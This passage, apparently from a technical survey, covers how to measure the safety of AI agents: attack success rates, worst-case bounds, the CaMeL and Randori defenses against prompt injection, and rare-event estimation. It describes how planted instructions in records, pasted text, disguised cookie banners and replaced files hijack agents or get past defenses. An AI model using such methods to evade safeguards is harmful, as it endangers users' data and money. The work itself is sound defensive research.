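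Anthropic's search for such cases also shows how much a rate depends on which transcripts are counted. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had Internet access found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mostly because the later scan included a vast number of transcripts in which such an incident could hardly have occurred.

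### Whether the order of agents is reliable

Even when the size of an average unsafe-action rate is unreliable, the rate can still rank two agents correctly. The ranking must be right if agent A, which has the lower rate, is no more likely than agent B to act unsafely in any situation or under any attack, and a given failure does the same harm whichever agent commits it. A is then at least as safe as B for every mix of tasks, every set of losses and every attacker. The ranking becomes unreliable when each agent is safer than the other in some situations or under some attacks.

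In the March 2026 competition, the ordering of models was stable, and attacks rarely carried over from weak models to strong ones. This suggests that agents sometimes come close to the simple case, but all of those attacks were of one kind.

Conley and Chang compared single-prompt attacks with attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. They sent each of 15 models 2,006 single prompts and also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The models had no tools, so the study tested chatbots rather than agents. For nine of the models, the success rates were as follows.

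| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

In 13 of the 36 pairs of these nine models, the model that looks safer on one test looks less safe on the other. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, looks much better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts and far worse in conversation. The table exaggerates the difference between the tests, because it includes the eight models whose rates differed most. At least one of the 13 reversals, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, could also be noise. Anthropic's models did well on both tests, with rates of at most 3.6% single-turn and 16.2% multi-turn.

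Conley and Chang read the Nova results as a sign that these models resist persistent attackers better than single prompts would suggest. This seems doubtful, because an attacker who has several turns can always stop after one, so the best multi-turn attack can't do worse than the best single prompt. On Nova Lite, 63.6% of the single prompts succeeded but only 28.9% of the multi-turn attacks did, most likely because the two tests used different attacks. A real attacker could use the single prompts. The models still rank differently in the two tests, which matters to anyone who picks a model from a single-turn table, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

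The order may also reflect general capability rather than safety. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis in which many safety benchmarks, including tests with fixed attacks, correlated strongly with general capability, while tests with adaptive attacks correlated with it much less. In the UK AISI scenarios, the more capable models behaved worse across three OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark that mostly tracked capability would have ranked GPT-6 Astra as the safest of the three and GPT-5.5 as the least safe, the reverse of how they behaved in those scenarios.

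If testers publish results for each scenario, a buyer can check whether the ranking of agents holds when the scenarios are weighted differently. An agent that ranks higher under every plausible mix of work is probably the better choice, at least against the attacks in the test and provided that neither agent is better at recognizing when it is being tested. If the ranking reverses when payments count for 5% of the work instead of 1%, the buyer has to find out how much of the work is payments.

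## Worst-case measures

An attacker who can choose the best attack has little reason to care about the average one, so some researchers try to measure the best attack directly. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows and $p(a)$ the chance that attack $a$ succeeds. The worst-case success rate is

$$W = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(a),$$

where the supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no attack's success rate exceeds. For a finite set of attacks, it is simply the maximum. An attack can be a single message or a whole strategy that changes with the agent's replies. In the earlier example, agent B's maximum of 80% covered only the 100 attacks in the benchmark, whereas $W$ also covers attacks that nobody has written yet.

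### Successes and failures are unequal evidence

If one attack works half the time, $W$ is at least 50%, however many other attacks fail. A failed attack shows only that that attack is weak. Rehberger's 10 successes in 15 runs imply with 95% confidence that $W$ is at least 38% for Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, if the threat model allows his kind of attack. Trajectory Labs' 720 failures do not set an upper bound on $W$. Herley's point about refuting claims of security therefore also applies to estimates of $W$.

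In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compared estimates of average and worst-case error for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing the pixels. A fair sample of ordinary images gives an unbiased estimate of the average error, but a measured worst case is "biased downwards" because the testers' attack may miss weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the measured and true worst case "obscurity", and suggest asking whether the test would have found a weakness if there had been one. Testers could check this for an agent by deliberately giving it a weakness and seeing whether their search for attacks finds it.

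Testing alone can give an upper bound on $W$ only if the testers can try every possible input. They can't, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ messages of 20 words. An upper bound needs either a proof that covers every attack at once or a design that removes the agent's ability to do the harm.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple design of the second kind, a customer-service agent that only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, and never reads the results. Instructions planted in the order can't hijack the agent, because they never reach it.

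### How cryptographers limit the attacker

Cryptographers routinely make claims about every possible attacker. In one standard definition, the attacker picks two messages, someone encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which one it was. Blind guessing is right half the time. The encryption is secure for a limit $t$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

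for every attacker who uses at most $t$ steps of computation. Without the limit, an attacker could try every key, and practically all the encryption in everyday use would fail the definition. With it, the numbers can be very reassuring. Someone who tries $2^{80}$ keys has about one chance in 280 trillion of hitting the right 128-bit key.

To rule out attacks cleverer than trying keys, cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. The proof covers every attacker, but experts believe the problem is hard largely because many people have failed to solve it, which is again the weaker kind of evidence. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) points out that a sudden insight could disprove such an assumption.

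AI models sometimes produce surprising results. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the AI model Claude Mythos Preview needed only a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures in two test challenges for HAWK, an undeployed candidate for a US standard. The model also improved the best known attack on a version of the AES cipher shortened from 10 rounds to 7, but that attack needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker.

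Figures like $2^{105}$ let users judge how serious a reported attack is. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on problems related to those behind two US standards. A panel of cryptographers replied in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the standards themselves than older attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expects the new attack to improve, however.

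Nobody has linked the difficulty of hijacking a language model to a hard mathematical problem in this way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defenses depend on the current kind of language model.

Good mathematics doesn't protect a badly written program. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing and Specter, 2021) studied the known vulnerabilities of eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Of these, 27.2% were cryptographic mistakes and 37.2% were memory-handling errors, which can occur in any software. Machine-checked proofs about the code reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries that their makers had formally verified. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, and four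 were in the verified specifications and proofs themselves. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for the makers that it is important to state precisely what such proofs guarantee, and said the makers had begun to revise their documentation.

### Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

The rule behind Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this rule to agents that need to do more than pick from a list. Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a boss named John Doe. CaMeL handles the request in five steps, which *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, also describes:

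1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, formats the entries and e-mails the result to John.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires a model to read untrusted text, such as the calendar entries, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
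4. The interpreter stores the value with labels that record where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might forbid e-mailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

The first four steps guarantee what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add an action to the plan. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent won't follow it, even if the instruction fools the quarantined model, so $W$ is zero for that outcome. The attacker can still rewrite the whole text of the e-mail to John. The policies in step 5 are meant to limit this kind of damage, where the actions are right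 but the data in them is wrong.

An attack success rate can't show whether an agent is guaranteed to resist attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on a group of cooperating agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them both with the CaMeL defense and without it. They warn that the zero success rate without CaMeL may be due more to the attacks than to the model. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, proposes reporting separately how often the model refuses an attack and how often the surrounding software blocks it. This would show which of the two stopped the attacks, but it wouldn't prove that the next attack will fail.

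### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, the interpreter tracking every value correctly and the policies suiting the task. Researchers have found problems with each of these assumptions.

Users sometimes paste text from a website into a request without noticing that it contains instructions, and the planning model then reads those instructions as the user's own. The same thing can happen when one agent gives orders to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues with three agents running CaMeL, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator pasted the resulting summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent trusted the whole request and also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside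 address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass untrusted values to each other through a separate channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

CaMeL's interpreter can also leak secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a program can reveal a secret by not changing a variable. For example, a variable starts out as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays unlabelled, so the program may freely send a message that depends on it. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the software that tracks secrets. Each retry can reveal one bit, so an attacker who can cause enough retries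 can reconstruct the entire secret.

Some attacks succeed even if the software works perfectly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Because the planning model can't see the screen, it has to plan for everything that might appear, including cookie banners. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie banner, so that the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. The click was in the plan, so control-flow integrity holds. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but found attacks that got past both checks.

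The hardest case is a task that requires the agent to follow instructions in untrusted data. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file and an attacker has replaced the bill, the agent can either pay the attacker or refuse the task.

### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof that, roughly, secrets can't influence what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program written in their language, including code that the model writes as it works. To keep the agent useful, Randori's planning model may "endorse" some untrusted data in advance, which allows that data into sensitive actions. The table compares Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each. The attack counts for CaMeL include only runs that finished.

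| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
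| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Randori avoided most of this loss, partly by allowing endorsement, but both successful attacks on it exploited an endorsement. In both, the agent had to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. The small differences in the table mean little because there were only 16 different tasks.

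These figures don't include the drop in task completion caused by the separation itself, because even CaMeL with its policies off keeps the planning model away from untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

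The performance loss is greater for agents that work from a screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when the agent gets five tries at each task. With one try, the figure is 28%. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters.

A company can recover some of the lost tasks by asking a person to approve or reject the actions its policies block. FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data much as CaMeL does. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked data this way needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than one that didn't, and completed as many tasks. No attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed that a person would catch every harmful action sent for approval.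 In Anthropic's coding study, people let most of the dangerous commands through.

### Can a worst case rank agents?

If the threat model doesn't limit the number of attempts, even a very weak attack will almost certainly succeed eventually. $W$ would then be close to 100% for nearly every agent that reads outside text and has powerful tools, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Gray Swan's 2025 competition came close to this situation, with every model at 100% scenario coverage.

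Cryptographers avoid this problem by limiting the attacker, and the same approach has separated good defenses from bad ones in image recognition. Uesato and colleagues allowed the attacker only small changes to each pixel and attacked five published defenses with a stronger search than the original testers had used.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
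|---|---|---|
| Denoising the image | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | at most 47% |
| Random changes to the image | 36% | below 1% |
| Non-differentiable processing | 15% | 0% |

Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images, had looked much worse than the two leaders but turned out to be the best of the five. A better attack might lower its 47% score, but the new ranking is far more useful than the original one.

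Testers can also compare what an attacker could achieve after taking over the agent completely. Suppose attackers can hijack two payment agents whenever they like. One can pay only approved suppliers, up to \$500 a day, and the other can send \$1 million to anyone. Both have a $W$ of 100%, but the most that an attacker can steal in a day differs by a factor of at least 2,000. To make this comparison, testers only need to examine the agents' permissions carefully, and the result is an upper bound if the software enforces them.

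Choosing the set of allowed attacks still takes judgment. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists that choice first among the sources of error in measuring a worst case. With images, a natural limit is that a person shouldn't notice the change. Text has no such limit, and a tester who lets the attacker edit the user's request will get a very different answer from one who doesn't. An average also depends on which attacks are included, and unlike a worst case, it needs a weight for each one. Adding attacks can't lower the worst case, so a set that is too narrow can only understate it. However, a single far-fetched attack can determine the score.

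Protection against the worst case can cost more than it saves. Suppose each completed banking task is worth \$2. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL's policies reduce the number of completed tasks by 14 out of 48, which costs about 58 cents per task attempted. The policies therefore pay for themselves only if they prevent a \$5,000 theft at least once in about 8,600 tasks. A company whose agent seldom reads text from strangers may reasonably decline to use them. The five successes in 622 attacks on CaMeL without policies are a poor guide to this decision, because the attacks came from a benchmark and weren't designed to beat CaMeL. A company can also restrict the policies to agents that handle money or private data.

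Finally, a proof covers only the property it states. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a program that would carry out any tool instruction in the file. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions without making the agent depart from its plan. The guarantee also does not cover accidents, such as the planning model misreading an honest request and deleting the wrong files.

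## Measures for rare and severe failures

An agent's worst possible action may be so rare that it never happens in a test. If no proof or permission limit rules that action out, evaluators have to estimate its probability, often from a test with no failures.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose that an agent acts unsafely in a share $p$ of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

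$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate networks through different interfaces, uses the rule to plan its sample sizes. To claim that agents do damage in fewer than 1% of runs, it needs a few hundred damage-free runs in each test condition.

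For the 720 failed prompt injections against Claude Code's auto mode, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But those were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If each attack either always works or never does, repeat runs add no information, so the effective sample size is 72 and the upper bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

The right bound depends on what it is meant to cover. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* treats runs as independent only within each test instance. On that assumption, 0.4% is a valid bound on the average attack success rate over those 72 scenarios, even if some are much easier to attack than others, because for the same average, unequal rates make it less likely that no attack succeeds. The bound is not safe for a larger population of attacks from which the 72 were randomly sampled. If 4%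 of that population always worked, a random sample of 72 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The truth may lie between these extremes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for clustered runs. With $m$ runs per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

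For 720 runs in groups of ten, this gives the following bounds.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Using $n_{\text{eff}}$ this way is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. But testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every run had the same result. They could estimate it from a weaker model on which some of the same attacks worked, although the correlation may differ between the two models.

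Published results don't always make clear whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been bad. The rate per response is more relevant to users, but Anthropic's figures don't give it.

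None of these bounds applies to an adaptive attacker. Kaur points out that a clean result places no upper bound on harm in use unless something links the test situations to the real ones. An adaptive campaign also counts as a single trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the response to the last. If ten separate campaigns all failed, the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success would be 26%, and that bound would apply only to campaigns of similar skill and effort.

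### Why testing alone cannot show a very low rate

By the rule of three, halving the failure rate that a tester wants to rule out doubles the number of failure-free runs needed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. To show with 95% confidence that its car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without an accident. If the company then changed the software, it would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

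Kaur calculated how often a test would find no harm at various true rates of harm. The calculation used test sizes of 520 and 2,100, which match a widely used set of harmful prompts and the largest of eight test suites that Kaur reviewed.

| True rate of harm | Clean with 520 prompts | Clean with 2,100 | Clean with 100,000 | Prompts needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
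| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

A clean test can be strong evidence when the failure in question is fairly common. Suppose someone wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or half that. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean prompts divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.03, while a single harmful output would nearly double them. (At the higher rates, a single harmful output in 520 would actually be reassuring, because a rate of 1% should produce about five.)

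Showing that one agent is safer than another takes still more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. *ANI-Gamut* proposes getting more information from each run by exposing different versions of a system to the same faults and examining the cases where only one version does damage.

A clean record also justifies less confidence about the future than people might expect. Suppose that, before testing, someone considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After $n$ independent clean runs, the chance that the next $n$ will also be clean is

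$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

or about one half. A thousand clean runs therefore justify roughly even odds on another thousand. Someone who expects a billion clean runs needs other evidence, such as a permission limit that rules the failure out or a good understanding of what causes it.

Errors in judging runs matter more as failures become rarer. If one run in 100,000 is unsafe and an AI judge wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms. People can recheck the flagged runs, but this won't reveal failures the judge missed.

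Very low failure rates still matter because people use these models so much. At a million queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will happen about once a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that nobody saw during development, and describes the study of such events as "still in its infancy".

### Making failures common and correcting for it

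Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer runs by deliberately creating the conditions for it, then correcting for how much more common those conditions are in the test. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a full disk, and the agent then deletes someone's files 10% of the time. If it never does so otherwise, its failure rate is 0.01%, and 1,000 ordinary test runs would probably include no failures. If the tester fills the disk in half of the 1,000 runs, about 50 of them should fail. Full disks are 500 times as common in this test as in real work, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 50/500 = 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs, or 0.01%.

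This method is called importance sampling. As before, let $q(x)$ be how often situation $x$ arises in use and $p(x)$ the chance of an unsafe action there. If the tester presents $x$ with frequency $g(x)$ instead, then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{g(x)}\,p(x),$$

so weighting each failure by $q(x)/g(x)$ gives the correct average. The saving depends on knowing where to look. If the agent also deletes files when a clock is wrong, and the tester has not made wrong clocks more common, most tests will miss that failure and give an estimate that is too low.

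Uesato and colleagues tested agents that steered a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. Because the finished agents rarely failed, the researchers trained a program to identify dangerous starting conditions from the failures of earlier versions of the same agents, which had failed more often during training. The program then chose the conditions for testing the finished agents.

With random testing, the typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. The guided search found a fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer (calculated before rounding). For the car, it found a crash in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold savings are smaller than the savings in finding a failure because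 an estimate has to cover all the important ways to fail, while a search can stop at the first failure.

The researchers also compared 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so they could not be ranked. The guided method picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked. The guided method relies on the earlier agents failing in similar ways to the finished one, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

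An adaptive attacker invalidates the estimate by changing $q(x)$. In the full-disk example, an attacker who can fill the disk at will raises the failure rate from 0.01% to 10%. No reweighting based on ordinary work would have predicted this. Searching for failures is still useful because the defender learns from it that full disks are dangerous.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model's input is text, which can vary in far more ways than the shape of a track. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts with a very simple version of the problem, which is to estimate how often each of three small models, given random text, produces a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, but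 limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare token and reweighted the results. Another group used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The best activation-based method split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

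The search methods were more accurate, but they need to find inputs that cause the failure. To show why this could be a problem, Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

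Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work, also on small models, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that for the rarest outputs, search methods often estimate a probability of exactly zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate it. Their own method estimates the probability in stages. If an event requires passing five stages, each with a 10% chance given the one before, its probability is one in 100,000, but each stage is common enough to measure.

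Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were overestimates. A tester might reasonably prefer the recombination method for a catastrophic failure.

More recent methods estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled its replies, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

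Angell and colleagues also showed that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the model's weights to make the failure more common. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. Yang and colleagues also tried the approach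 of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which explores outputs by making small changes to them, but it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Two papers from October 2026 try to avoid some of the difficulty of building a suitable altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts sampling toward unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reverses the effect of fine-tuning to make a failure common, measures how often it occurs, and uses that measurement to estimate the rate in the actual fine-tuned model.

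Applying these methods to agents will be harder. Angell and colleagues tested single replies, and Yang and colleagues' larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one run, and the run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each of 1,000 ratios is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so small differences between the models can make an estimate very unstable. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to a model's internals, which most outside testers of commercial models lack, though the developers could use the method.

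Angell et al. and Yang et al. hold the request fixed, but an attacker can reword it. In one of Angell et al.'s examples, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give harmful advice on spreading xenophobia was about one in a million. They had another AI model reword the request 25 times without trying to make it an attack, and the chance rose to 19% with the most harmful rewording. An estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with another. It can still help a developer check how often a known attack works after a fix.

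### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Even if no query in a test causes a failure, some may have come closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. They estimated each query's probability $p$ of producing the unwanted behavior and converted it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

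Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, $\psi_n$ rises almost linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger $n$.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has a $p$ above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above one in 10,000. Increasing $n$ tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, changes the exponent of $p$ from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its size. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by the same factor. The forecast $p$ for the riskiest query is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no failures.

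Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

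These forecasts mostly used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. These predictions were correct in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues' estimates need less compute, which makes this more realistic method easier to apply. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results.

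The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues had one AI model write all the queries from fixed instructions, and they did not study adaptive attackers. An attacker who uses each response to improve the next query may find a failure in a few dozen attempts that would take millions of random queries to find. A developer can update the forecast as new queries arrive, which should help if attackers change slowly but not if someone suddenly finds a much better attack.

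### How much the failures cost

In the earlier example of mail and payments, the agent that failed less often lost more money. A rare, very large loss can make the gap much wider, as in these results from 1,000 runs of two other imaginary agents.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | \$100 in nine runs, \$1,000,000 in one | \$100 in fifty runs |
| Unsafe-action rate | 1% | 5% |
| Mean loss per run | about \$1,001 | \$5 |
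| Mean loss in the worst 1% of runs | \$100,090 | \$100 |

Agent 1 has the lower unsafe-action rate, but its mean loss is about 200 times as high. The last row is a tail measure, which covers the worst 1% of the 1,000 runs. For Agent 1, those ten runs are its ten failures, which cost \$1,000,900 in total, or \$100,090 each on average. A percentile could fail to show this difference, because the tenth-largest loss is \$100 for both agents.

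Here the mean loss alone shows that Agent 2 is the better choice. The tail measure becomes useful when two agents have similar means. Suppose a third agent loses \$1,001 in every run, and a company with \$500,000 in reserve plans to give an agent 100 tasks. The third agent would cost the company about \$100,000, which it could survive, while Agent 1 would have about a 10% chance of bankrupting it.

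Both measures depend heavily on whether the rare loss appears in the test. If Agent 1's true chance of losing \$1 million is one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of including no such loss. With only the nine small losses, Agent 1 would have a mean loss of \$0.90 and a mean of \$90 in its worst 1% of runs, and would look better than Agent 2 on every row of the table. Even if the large loss occurs once, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so its contribution to the mean could range from \$25 to \$5,600 per run.

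A tail measure can also dilute a very rare loss. A \$1 million loss in one run out of a million adds only \$1 to the mean, and at most \$100 to the mean of the worst 1%. An evaluator worried about that loss needs to look at a much smaller tail, and measuring it requires either far more runs or the estimators described above.

Estimates of rare, severe failures based on ordinary runs are even less reliable when an agent faces attackers, because attackers can aim for the most expensive failure. If an attacker can trigger Agent 1's million-dollar failure at will, its low rate in testing doesn't predict how often it will happen under attack.

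Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a tail measure to control an agent while it works. Before each step, their system generates several possible outcomes, gives each a risk score, and combines the highest scores into

$$M = \int_{\alpha}^{1} \sigma(u)\,C(u)\,du.$$

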